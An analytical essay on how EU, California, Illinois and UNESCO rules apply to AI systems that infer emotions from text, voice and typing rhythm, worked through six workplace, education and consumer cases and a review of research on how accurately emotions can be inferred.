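Developers can build voice assistants on Google's Gemini models through the Live API. Google's *Live API capabilities guide* describes a setting called "affective dialog", which lets Gemini adapt its response style to the speaker's expression and tone. Developers turn it on in the assistant's configuration. The guide recommends Gemini 3.8 Live for most voice assistants but doesn't specify which models support the setting.

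Google Cloud's *Gemini 2.5 Flash with Gemini Live API* describes affective dialog as the ability to understand and respond to "users' emotional expressions". Google's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Live* says a later model is better at recognising pitch and pace and at adjusting to a user's frustration or confusion. OpenAI's *Advancing voice intelligence with new models in the API* makes a more limited claim, that GPT-Realtime-2 can speak empathetically when a user is frustrated. This claim is about the model's own voice, and the frustration could be apparent from the user's words.

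Affective dialog is an emotion recognition system under the AI Act if its purpose is to infer emotions from a voice. Google's documentation refers to emotional expressions, so it would be hard for Google to argue that the setting only matches the user's way of speaking, for example by answering a slow speaker slowly, without inferring her feelings. If the setting qualifies, a shop that switches it on for callers must already tell them, and an employer who switches it on in an assistant for staff risks breaking the workplace ban.

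### Case 1: Frustration scores for named workers

An employer connects a general-purpose model to the company chat and has it score each support worker's frustration every day.

The European Commission reads the EU's ban on emotion inference in the workplace as limited to inferences from biometric data. On that reading, the ban doesn't cover the score, which comes only from typed words.

The system will probably be high-risk from December 2027 under point 4 of Annex III, which covers monitoring workers' performance and behaviour. In its draft guidelines, the European Commission counts responsiveness to clients and patterns of interaction with colleagues as behaviour, and a chat log shows both. It also considers systematic monitoring sufficient even if the results never affect anyone's pay. The draft would exempt a tool that supports workers in their tasks and alerts only the worker herself,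 unless its maker designed it to press her to work harder. These details could change before the Commission adopts the final version, which is due by the end of 2026 according to European Partnership for Democracy's *Intentionality Unlocked*.

If the supplier's terms exclude this use, the employer probably becomes the provider of a high-risk system by adding it, even though doing so takes only one sentence. The employer would then have to document and assess the system.

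The GDPR already applies. The employer would probably rely on legitimate interests, but the decision against Budapest Bank suggests that daily scoring of every worker would be hard to justify. The outcome would depend on the employer's reasons and safeguards.

In California, AB 1883 forbids the scoring from 1 January 2027, because its plain text, which GovBuddy reproduces, counts tools that collect employees' communications as surveillance tools. The law leaves in force any city or county rules that give these employees more protection.

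Illinois's biometric privacy act also doesn't apply, because it explicitly excludes writing samples. The employer may still have to tell workers about the software. Since January 2026, the Illinois Human Rights Act has required employers to notify employees when they use AI for decisions such as promotion or discipline.

Now suppose the worker is a courier who finds deliveries through an app and writes to its support chat. In the EU, the Platform Work Directive forbids the platform to infer her emotional state from any kind of data, including text. She may have to rely on the GDPR instead if her government missed the deadline for putting the directive into national law. In California, AB 1883 does not protect her if the app engages her as an independent contractor. A delivery company would therefore face its strictest rule for couriers in the EU and for employees in California.

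### Case 2: Only the team's average

The employer now sees a single weekly figure for the whole team. Either the model scores each worker and a program averages the scores, or the model reads all the messages together, without names, and returns one number.

In California, the outcome depends on the words "an individual's emotional state". If the model scores each worker first, the plain text forbids it, even if the program deletes the scores before anyone sees them. If the model reads the messages together, the result is uncertain. The employer can argue that the model assessed only the group. A worker could reply that a model can't assess the group without assessing the people in it, but it would be difficult to prove what happens inside the model.

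On the Commission's reading, the EU's workplace ban doesn't apply to either method, because the input is text. High-risk status is less certain. Scoring each worker is profiling even if the manager sees only the average, so the employer couldn't use the exemption for limited tasks. The second method, a pooled team score, is more likely to fall outside point 4. It resembles a tool that the Commission's draft excludes, which follows a company's reputation in online comments without analysing specific comments or users. But the commenters in that example are not workers the company manages, so the comparison is imperfect.

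The GDPR still covers the messages while the model reads them. An average can also reveal an individual's score. Suppose four workers average 0.5 one week. The next week one is on holiday, the other three score the same as before, and the average falls to 0.4. The four scores added up to 2.0 and the three add up to 1.2, so the absent worker's score was 0.8. Real scores would vary from week to week, but a manager of a small team could often make a good guess.

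OpenAI's clause refers to an individual's emotions and Anthropic's policy allows aggregated analysis, so the second method probably complies with both. Illinois's biometric privacy act doesn't apply to either method, for the same reason as in the first case.

### Case 3: A tutor that notices frustration

A university gives its students a tutoring bot built on a general-purpose model and instructs it to watch for frustration. When a student types "I've tried this four times and it still makes no sense", the bot slows down and offers an easier example.

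The EU's ban covers universities, but the European Commission reads it as excluding the bot because the bot uses only words. The Commission also writes in its draft that tutoring systems that give personalised feedback should not be high-risk. That changes if the results count towards a grade. If the bot told a lecturer that the student became frustrated easily, and the lecturer took this into account in the student's final mark, the bot would probably be high-risk.

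The university then adds typing rhythm. A language model receives only the finished message, so a developer has to write code that times the keystrokes and passes the result to the model, such as a note that the student paused for forty seconds and typed in unusually hard or fast bursts. The Commission treats typing rhythm as biometric data, so the ban now applies. This is a regulator's interpretation, but the Act's reference to "behavioural characteristics" supports it.

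The university's good intentions don't help, because the ban's only written exceptions are for medical and safety reasons. The Commission tolerates emotion recognition in role-play for trainee teachers, where the results can't affect their evaluation. The university could cite that example, but the Commission gave it for a particular kind of training, not for tutoring in general. Although the university can't analyze a student's keystrokes to find out whether she needs help, it may do so to catch cheating in an exam, which the draft treats as high-risk but legal.

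The bot might also predict from her typing that she is about to drop out of the course. The Future of Privacy Forum gives dropping out as an example of an intention, and it is unclear whether the ban covers intentions.

As written, California's AB 1883 protects employees but not students. The state's privacy act applies to businesses, so it generally doesn't cover public or non-profit universities. Illinois's biometric privacy act doesn't list typing rhythm as a biometric identifier, so it covers neither version of the bot. OpenAI's terms appear to forbid both versions, including the one that reads only what the student writes.

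### Case 4: An applicant's emotional stability

A recruiter pastes the transcript of an interview into a chatbot and asks whether the applicant is emotionally stable.

In the EU, a transcript of the words alone should count as text, so on the Commission's reading the workplace ban doesn't apply. But point 4 of Annex III covers systems intended to evaluate candidates, whatever data they use. The Commission's draft gives the example of a system that scores applicants' written or spoken answers to decide whom to invite. A recruiter who uses the chatbot this way for every applicant may become the provider of a high-risk system. It is unclear whether using it once would be enough.

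The chatbot's answer could also be health data under the GDPR. "Emotionally unstable" can be an everyday description, but it also appears in the name of a personality disorder in the World Health Organization's older classification of diseases. If the answer suggests an illness, which the recruiter can't fully control, the recruiter needs an exception under Article 9 and probably has none.

She then uploads the recording and asks the chatbot again. The applicant's voice is biometric data, and the Commission interprets the workplace ban as protecting applicants. Her best defence is that emotional stability is a lasting trait, while an emotion is a passing state. That might work if the chatbot judged the trait without inferring any emotion, but its answer would probably depend partly on inferring from the voice that the applicant was nervous or irritated. The ban therefore probably applies,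 even to a single upload, because it covers using a system to infer emotions as well as selling one. This conclusion depends on the Commission's interpretation, and the argument about traits is unsettled.

California's AB 1883 doesn't cover the transcript or the recording, because an applicant is not yet an employee. Illinois's biometric privacy act doesn't cover the transcript, and it covers the recording only if the software makes a voiceprint. Whether a general-purpose audio model does so is an open question.

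The federal Americans with Disabilities Act may matter more in both states. It forbids employers to require medical examinations before offering someone a job. In *Karraker v. Rent-A-Center* (2005), the Seventh Circuit held that a personality test designed partly to reveal mental illness was a medical examination, even though the employer had used it only to choose people for promotion. An applicant could argue that asking a chatbot about her emotional stability is also a medical examination. The recruiter could reply that the chatbot gave an impression, not a clinical test result. That question is open too, and it arises whether the chatbot receives a transcript or a recording.

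The suppliers' terms are stricter than AB 1883. OpenAI forbids classifying people by their personal traits. Besides its rule on emotions, Anthropic requires a qualified person to review any recommendation used to screen applicants, and requires the recruiter to tell applicants about the use of AI.

### Case 5: A chatbot that remembers a depression

A woman tells a consumer chatbot in March that her doctor has diagnosed her with depression, and the chatbot saves this in its memory. In May she asks for holiday ideas, and it suggests quiet places close to home. In June it shows her an advertisement for a sleep supplement, chosen because of the diagnosis.

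The AI Act's ban doesn't apply, because she is neither at work nor in education. In the EU, the governing rule is Article 9 of the GDPR. Her diagnosis is health data under the GDPR's plain wording, so the company normally needs her explicit consent to use it. If she had only described sleepless nights and the chatbot had noted "likely depressed", the company would normally need the same consent under the Court of Justice's case law.

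If she clearly asked the chatbot to remember the diagnosis and consider it in its suggestions, that could count as explicit consent to using it for the holiday ideas, provided the company had properly informed her, but not for the advertisement. The Digital Services Act's ban on using sensitive data for advertising may not help her, because it applies to online platforms, which spread their users' content to the public. A chatbot that only answers her privately may not count as an online platform.

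The rule is harder to apply if the chatbot's memory consists of notes in ordinary language. It might save "prefers calm plans that need little energy" without mentioning depression. The note results from her illness, but it would also describe many healthy people. Whether such a note is health data on its own is an open question. The company would have a weak argument that it isn't if it kept the diagnosis beside the note or used the note to sell treatments.

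California law lets the company use the diagnosis until she objects. After that, the company may still personalise its answers as an average user would expect, but it must stop using the diagnosis to choose advertisements. The rule is fairly clear if she stated the diagnosis herself. If the company inferred it, whether the rule applies depends on the Attorney General's view that a business also "collects" what it infers. From July 2027, Adam's Law would forbid the advertisement if she were a child.

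In Illinois, the biometric privacy act doesn't cover what she typed, and the therapy law applies only if the company offers the chatbot as therapy.

### Case 6: One angry email

A manager pastes an email from a colleague into a chatbot and asks whether she is angry with him.

On the Commission's reading, Article 5(1)(f) of the AI Act does not forbid his question, because the ban covers only emotion inference from biometric data. A court could instead apply the article literally, since he is using an AI system to infer a person's emotions at work, but it would probably be reluctant to threaten a company with a €35 million fine over one email. The use is also unlikely to be high-risk, because the Commission's draft refers to systematic monitoring of workers.

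The GDPR applies because the manager acts for his employer and the email is about an identifiable person. Help with one difficult reply is much easier to justify than a daily score for everyone. The manager creates a bigger problem if he uses his private account, because he then sends a colleague's personal data to a supplier that may have no contract with his employer.

In California, it is unclear whether the ban applies if an employee wrote the email, because a court might not treat a separate chatbot as a surveillance tool. If a customer wrote it, the ban doesn't apply, because the manager isn't using AI on an employee. Illinois's biometric privacy act clearly doesn't apply to the email in either case.

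OpenAI's terms seem to forbid the question, since they contain no exception for trivial uses. Anthropic's terms are less clear. Asking one question is hardly building an emotion recognition system, but it might count as a "technique".

### The results compared

| Case | EU workplace and education ban | Other EU law | California | Illinois biometric privacy act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Named workers' chat scores | Doesn't apply (regulator's reading) | High-risk from December 2027 (regulator's reading); GDPR balancing test (open) | Forbidden from January 2027 (plain text) | Doesn't apply (plain text) |
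| 1. The same for a courier | Doesn't apply (regulator's reading) | Forbidden by the Platform Work Directive (plain text) | AB 1883 doesn't protect contractors (plain text) | Doesn't apply (plain text) |
| 2. Team average | Doesn't apply (regulator's reading) | High-risk status open if the model reads all messages together | Forbidden if the model scores individuals first (plain text); otherwise open | Doesn't apply (plain text) |
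| 3. Tutor, typed words | Doesn't apply (regulator's reading) | Not high-risk unless it affects grades (regulator's reading) | AB 1883 doesn't protect students (plain text) | Doesn't apply (plain text) |
| 3. Tutor, typing rhythm | Applies (regulator's reading) | The ban decides the case | AB 1883 doesn't protect students (plain text) | Doesn't apply (plain text) |
| 4. Applicant, transcript | Doesn't apply (regulator's reading) | High-risk from December 2027 if used routinely (plain text); health data (open) | AB 1883 doesn't protect applicants (plain text) | Doesn't apply (plain text) |
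| 4. Applicant, audio | Probably applies (regulator's reading; traits open) | Health data (open) | AB 1883 doesn't protect applicants (plain text) | Depends on whether the software makes a voiceprint (open) |
| 5. Remembered depression | Doesn't apply (plain text) | Explicit consent normally needed (plain text) | Allowed until the user objects (plain text; regulator's reading for an inferred label) | Doesn't apply (plain text) |
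| 6. One email | Doesn't apply (regulator's reading) | Not high-risk (regulator's reading); GDPR applies (plain text) | Open for an employee's email; allowed for a customer's (plain text) | Doesn't apply (plain text) |

The firmest prohibitions on inferring emotions from text come from laws that apply regardless of the kind of data, but those laws protect only certain groups, such as Californian employees and European couriers. The EU's general workplace ban could protect many more people, but it covers text only under an interpretation that no court has confirmed.

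## Should the rule depend on the kind of data?

From January 2027 California forbids employers to score an employee's mood, whether from her voice or from her messages. The EU's workplace ban, as the European Commission reads it, covers only the score from her voice. The argument for a source-neutral rule like California's has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The harm comes from a powerful party acting on a claim about someone's mind.
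2. Text yields the same claim as a face or a voice.
3. The same rule should therefore apply to all of them.

Horiuchi illustrates the argument with two versions of a case in which software labels a job applicant emotionally unstable. The software infers this from neural signals in one version and from her writing and old posts in the other. Everything else is the same, including the score's format and range of accuracy, the employer who receives it, how long the employer stores it, and the hiring decision. She loses the same job for the same reason in both versions, so it would be hard to explain to her why the law protects her in only one.

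The example assumes that the two scores are equally accurate. Experiments would have to test whether feelings can be inferred as accurately from words as from a face or voice.

### A rule that starts from the claim

Horiuchi's proposed rule applies when three conditions are met. Technology must produce or materially shape a score, label or similar output. Someone must present or use that output as evidence of a person's thinking, feelings, intentions or psychological disposition. The output must also be linkable to an identifiable person. The rule still applies if a vendor calls its mood score "engagement" or "risk", or if the score is wrong.

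Seven yes-or-no questions then determine how strict the rules are.

| Level | When it applies | Example | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tier 1 | No higher level applies | A mood diary that stays on the user's phone | Explain the limits, allow deletion, don't pass data on by default |
| Tier 2 | Invasive or continuous monitoring, close integration with the body, disclosure of something like mental health, or a vulnerable user | Ongoing mood inference in voluntary health support | Test validity for the stated use, ask for renewable permission, let the person pause it |
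| Tier 3 | A major decision such as hiring, a heavy cost for refusing, or a serious error that is hard to reverse | Either version of the applicant's score | Independent review, testing for the actual use, a way to contest the result |
| Presumptive ban | Secret or coerced inference about something like mental health or religion, combined with a major decision or manipulation; or an automated intervention that materially affects someone without her consent | Secret political profiling to reject applicants | Stop, unless a narrow legal exception applies |

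In this scheme, the source of the data matters only after the trigger applies. If the applicant's neural signals came from an implant, the employer would have extra duties concerning bodily safety and the implant's removal.

Horiuchi puts both versions of the applicant's score in Tier 3, but his own questions could place both under the presumptive ban. An applicant who refuses the test may lose her chance of the job, and emotional instability is arguably the kind of sensitive attribute he has in mind. He describes the thresholds as provisional, and nobody has tested whether regulators would apply them consistently.

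### How well a face shows an emotion

*Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019), the best-known review of the evidence on faces, examined more than 1,000 published findings to see whether particular facial movements reliably indicate anger, sadness, happiness, disgust, fear or surprise. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Weaknesses in Emotion Expression Research Outlined in New Report*, people scowl only about 25% of the time when they are angry, and they also scowl when concentrating. Software that treated a scowl as anger would therefore miss about three-quarters of angry moments and flag some people who were only concentrating.

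*Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* covered adults in developed countries and in small, remote cultures, as well as children and people blind from birth. According to the association's summary, the studies of how people move their faces during emotional events don't support the common view, and a smile might signal submission instead of happiness. The summary also notes that there are few controlled observations from remote cultures.

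In *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states*, researchers analysed photographs of actors responding to detailed scenarios covering 13 emotions. Only fear, happiness and surprise had facial patterns that were even moderately reliable and specific.

This evidence undermines claims that a product can translate an expression directly into a feeling. But facial movements do sometimes vary with emotions, and a system that also took the situation into account might do better than one that measured only the face.

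### How well a text shows an emotion

Tests of text software usually compare its labels with those of other readers, who are guessing too. Several recent studies instead asked the writers.

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) collected 729 social media posts from 123 people in the United States for *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* The writers labelled each of their posts with one or more of 27 emotions, or as neutral. Five language models and several human readers then did the same. The researchers compared these labels with the writers' own using the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a reader adds emotions the writer didn't choose or misses ones the writer did. The models' combined answers scored 0.40. Human readers who shared the writer's age group, gender and race scored 0.32, and other human readers scored 0.28.

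The models therefore did better than people, but averaged across the emotions, only 38% of the labels they assigned matched the writer's. They did well when the words were explicit, such as "happy" or "thank you", and badly when the post gave few clues or when the writer marked an emotional-sounding post as neutral. The study is limited as evidence about feelings in text, because the writers labelled what a post expressed, which may differ from what they felt, and more than half of the posts included images. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so current ones may score higher. But even a better model can't recover what isn't in the words, since, as Li and colleagues point out, someone who writes that she got a cup of coffee could be in almost any mood.

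Agreement is higher when people write about their feelings on request. *UKP_Psycontrol at SemEval-2026 Task 2* (Hryhoryeva, Zurinaga and colleagues, 2026) describes the winning entry in a competition based on texts by American service-industry workers. The workers had answered "How are you feeling?" in short essays or lists of words, and rated their own valence (negative to positive) and arousal (calm to agitated). The training data contained 2,764 entries from 137 workers. On the test data, GPT-5's estimates correlated with the workers' ratings at 0.67 for valence and 0.55 for arousal, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none.

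An employer shouldn't expect the same result from a company chat, where nobody has asked the worker how she feels. For workers already in the data, Hryhoryeva and colleagues also gave the models the workers' earlier texts and their own ratings, which an employer wouldn't normally have. They noticed in early tests that the models tended to choose scores that were too strong, so they told the models to pick the weakest value the text supported. A manager who just asks for a number from 0 to 1 gives no such instruction, and the worker's "frustrated, 0.8" might have been lower if he had.

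The most direct test of the second premise compares voice and words from the same people. *What You Feel Is Not What They See* (El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost, 2026) used 273 spoken monologues, averaging about two minutes, whose speakers rated their feelings immediately afterwards. One model analysed the sound and a language model analysed the transcripts. The researchers compared each model's estimates with the speakers' ratings, using a statistic similar to correlation that also penalises estimates at the wrong level. The voice model scored 0.26 for valence and the language model 0.34, but both scored close to zero for arousal.

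The voice model scored much higher, 0.48, when El-Tawil and colleagues compared its arousal estimates with outside listeners' labels. It had learned how agitated people sound to others, which was almost unrelated to how agitated they felt.

The language model's agreement on valence rose to 0.8 when speakers discussed something that mattered a great deal to them personally, and fell to almost zero when they didn't. The same model estimated how much each topic mattered, and the researchers checked only a tenth of those estimates by hand. Messages in a support team's chat are mostly about orders and passwords, so they probably resemble the conversations about less personal topics. The study used transcripts of speech, so its results are only suggestive for typed messages.

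Tone can also change without a clear change in mood. In the pilot trial *GenAI-DBT* (2026), people who practised mindfulness with a specialised chatbot began to write more positively than people who used a general one, but the two groups' ratings of their own mood didn't differ significantly. The researchers conclude that sentiment analysis can add to self-reports but not replace them. *Beyond Her* (2026), a study of AI companions, asked users how they felt because emotional states are "only weakly expressed in text".

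Lasting conditions may be easier to infer if people describe them at length. In *Metareasoning constraints couple narratives, affect and cognition* (2025), language models scored people's own accounts, and the scores correlated at 0.56 to 0.78 with the same people's answers to a depression questionnaire. The models overestimated the symptoms of people who reported none and underestimated severe ones. The researchers suggest that these correlations are near the realistic upper limit, since other texts reveal less about the writer's inner state.

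Inferring personality is a separate question. In earlier work that Horiuchi cites, Peters and Matz had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 estimate five personality traits from up to 200 of a person's old Facebook posts. The estimates had an average correlation of 0.29 with people's own reports. Of these results, this is the closest to the applicant's label of "emotionally unstable", and a correlation that low is a poor basis for rejecting anyone.

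### Weak science as a reason for a ban

The scientific doubts that Recital 44 of the AI Act gives as one reason for the workplace ban also apply to text. People express the same feeling in different words, and a given phrase can come from more than one feeling. The two studies of written posts and essays used only people in the United States, so they can't show how well the models would do with workers in other countries and languages.

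Text may be somewhat better than voice at showing whether a person feels good or bad, but the labels employers buy require finer distinctions. "Frustrated" and "disappointed" are both negative and differ mainly in arousal, which neither the voice nor the transcript revealed in El-Tawil's monologues. The scientific reason for the ban therefore gives little support for forbidding voice scores while allowing chat scores.

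The same evidence partly supports the second premise. Text and voice are both used to make claims about what a person feels, and in ordinary conversation those claims are about equally doubtful. But text can reveal much more when a person writes openly about something important.

More accurate software would weaken the case for restricting it based on errors, but strengthen the case based on what correct inferences make possible. Horiuchi distinguishes these two harms. An employer may rely on a wrong score, while a correct score can expose something a person wanted to keep private or give someone a means of exploiting her. Häuselmann and Fosch-Villaronga give the example of an airline customer who is anxious about ticket prices. A seller that detects her anxiety can charge her more, and it profits only if the detection is right.

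At work, better accuracy would probably strengthen the case for a restriction. An employer who knows for certain which workers resent the new rota, before any of them has complained, has more power over them than one whose software is unreliable. If weak science were the only reason for a ban, the ban would lose its justification as models improved, but Recital 44 also cites the imbalance of power, which would remain. Better accuracy has a different effect when the inference serves the person being assessed. A companion app that must detect suicidal thoughts does more good and less harm as it becomes more accurate.

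### Reasons to keep the source in the rule

The best moral argument for treating body signals differently from text is that people can't control their heartbeat the way they control their words. A worker who doesn't want her employer to know she is angry can write a polite message, but a wristband that tracks her pulse would still reveal her anger. This explains why a legislator might regulate body signals first.

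But she has less choice about her words than it seems. She wrote her messages to colleagues and customers, not to a program that grades her mood, and she can't do her job without writing. The applicant wrote her old posts before she knew this employer existed. If workers protect themselves by writing as blandly as possible, that is also a harm. Häuselmann and Fosch-Villaronga warn that people who feel watched and classified may limit what they say. A worker might stop telling her manager that a rota is unsafe. The difference between words and heartbeats is therefore a better reason for stricter rules on body signals, as in Horiuchi's scheme, than for having no rule on text.

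A biometric test is also easier to apply, because an inspector only has to check what data goes into a system. Under Horiuchi's trigger, the inspector would have to examine the configuration, the documentation and how people use the output, which is slower and leaves more room for dispute.

However, the biometric test is hard to apply in borderline cases. Lawyers already have to argue about whether it covers typing rhythm, transcripts that mention a raised voice, and face scans that identify nobody. Models that accept both speech and text will make such cases common. The test also gives employers a reason to switch from recordings to transcripts, even though transcripts may give them a slightly better estimate of a worker's mood. AB 1883 shows that a legislature can write a ban that applies regardless of the data's source, though its definition of a surveillance tool also leaves difficult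 cases.

A more serious risk is that the rule could also apply to ordinary conversation. A chatbot can hardly answer a person well without responding to her tone, and a rule that treated every such response as a regulated inference would cover almost every chatbot. Horiuchi excludes ordinary text prediction and personalisation based only on choices a person has expressed. But he counts even a passing inference if it guides a reply, so a helpdesk bot set up to slow down for frustrated customers would probably fall into Tier 1. Its operator would then have to explain the inference and its limits to customers, even for routine requests such as refunds.

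Limiting a source-neutral rule to work, education and similar settings would remove most of these cases. The rule could also apply only when someone other than the person concerned receives the inference or uses it against her. The worker's assistant could then apologise for a third failed request, but it couldn't report her frustration to her manager. This second limit would exempt a company that uses an inferred weakness to manipulate a customer without telling anyone, unless the rule counted manipulation as using the inference against her.

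Others would go further and regulate only what people do with an inference. The first premise seems to support them, since it implies that the harm comes from acting on the claim. Horiuchi considers this the most serious alternative to his proposal. It would work well for automatic dismissals, where a regulator can identify the decision and who made it. It works less well when a manager has seen "hostile" beside a worker's name for six months and then prefers someone else for promotion. The worker may never be able to prove that the label influenced him, and several people may have passed it on by then. A rule that applies when software produces the label gives her a chance to challenge it earlier.

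The last objection is that legal terms such as "mental data" may make weak guesses seem authoritative. Horiuchi answers that a score would not become valid by falling under his rule, and that a court or employer might have to exclude it for lack of evidence. This is a good answer in principle, but in practice a vendor whose software had passed an independent review would advertise the result. The objection is therefore stronger against tiers of duties, including the EU's high-risk rules, than against a ban, under which vendors would have no approval to advertise.

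For employment, these answers support restricting emotion inference whatever kind of data it uses, with additional protection for body signals. They support this much less for consumer chatbots, because users can usually leave and often want the chatbot to respond to their tone.

### UNESCO's recommendation

The widest official statement in favour of source-neutral protection comes from UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture. Its 194 member states adopted the Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology in November 2025. Although the title refers to technology that interacts with the nervous system, four paragraphs that Horiuchi analyses go beyond it:

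- Paragraph 17 asks states to apply the same ethical principles to neural, indirect neural and non-neural data that allow inferences about mental states.
- Paragraph 83 recommends flexible regulation in tiers that depend on risk.
- Paragraphs 85 and 86 ask states to consider treating all such data as sensitive personal data. They also address companies that make a service conditional on the data, share them without a legal basis or explicit opt-in, or use them for targeted advertising without free and informed consent.

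The words "non-neural data" seem broad enough to include a chat message. However, the examples in a brochure by UNESCO's Canadian, German and British national commissions are all measurements of the body, namely eye tracking, heart rate variability and skin conductance. The drafting history may support the broader reading. According to *Cognitive frontiers*, the 2024 draft used the term "cognitive biometric data" for inferences from devices and biosensors. The drafters may have chosen the final text's wider wording to include other sources, or they may simply have preferred a different name.

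According to the brochure's summary of the rules on work, states should prohibit employers from collecting or using data that allow inferences about mental states if the purpose is illegitimate or workers haven't agreed to it. The ban would cover the worker's frustration score if her messages count as such data.

The recommendation doesn't bind anyone. UN News (2025) describes it as guidance that can form the basis of national policies, and Horiuchi notes that it assigns no duties to particular parties and provides no remedies. So a worker can't sue her employer for ignoring it. Inside Privacy's *UNESCO Adopts First Global Framework on Neurotechnology Ethics*, an analysis by lawyers at Covington, suggests that it might still become a starting point for legislation or support arguments under existing laws such as the GDPR. The lawyers add that UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI partly inspired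 the EU's AI Act.

Paragraph 85 concerns data that allow an inference, and almost any personal message allows one. If a country copied the paragraph word for word, every company chat could become sensitive data, even if no one used it to judge a mood. Legislators could avoid this by protecting a message as sensitive only once someone uses it to infer the writer's state of mind, much as Colorado's privacy rules already do for inferences about health.
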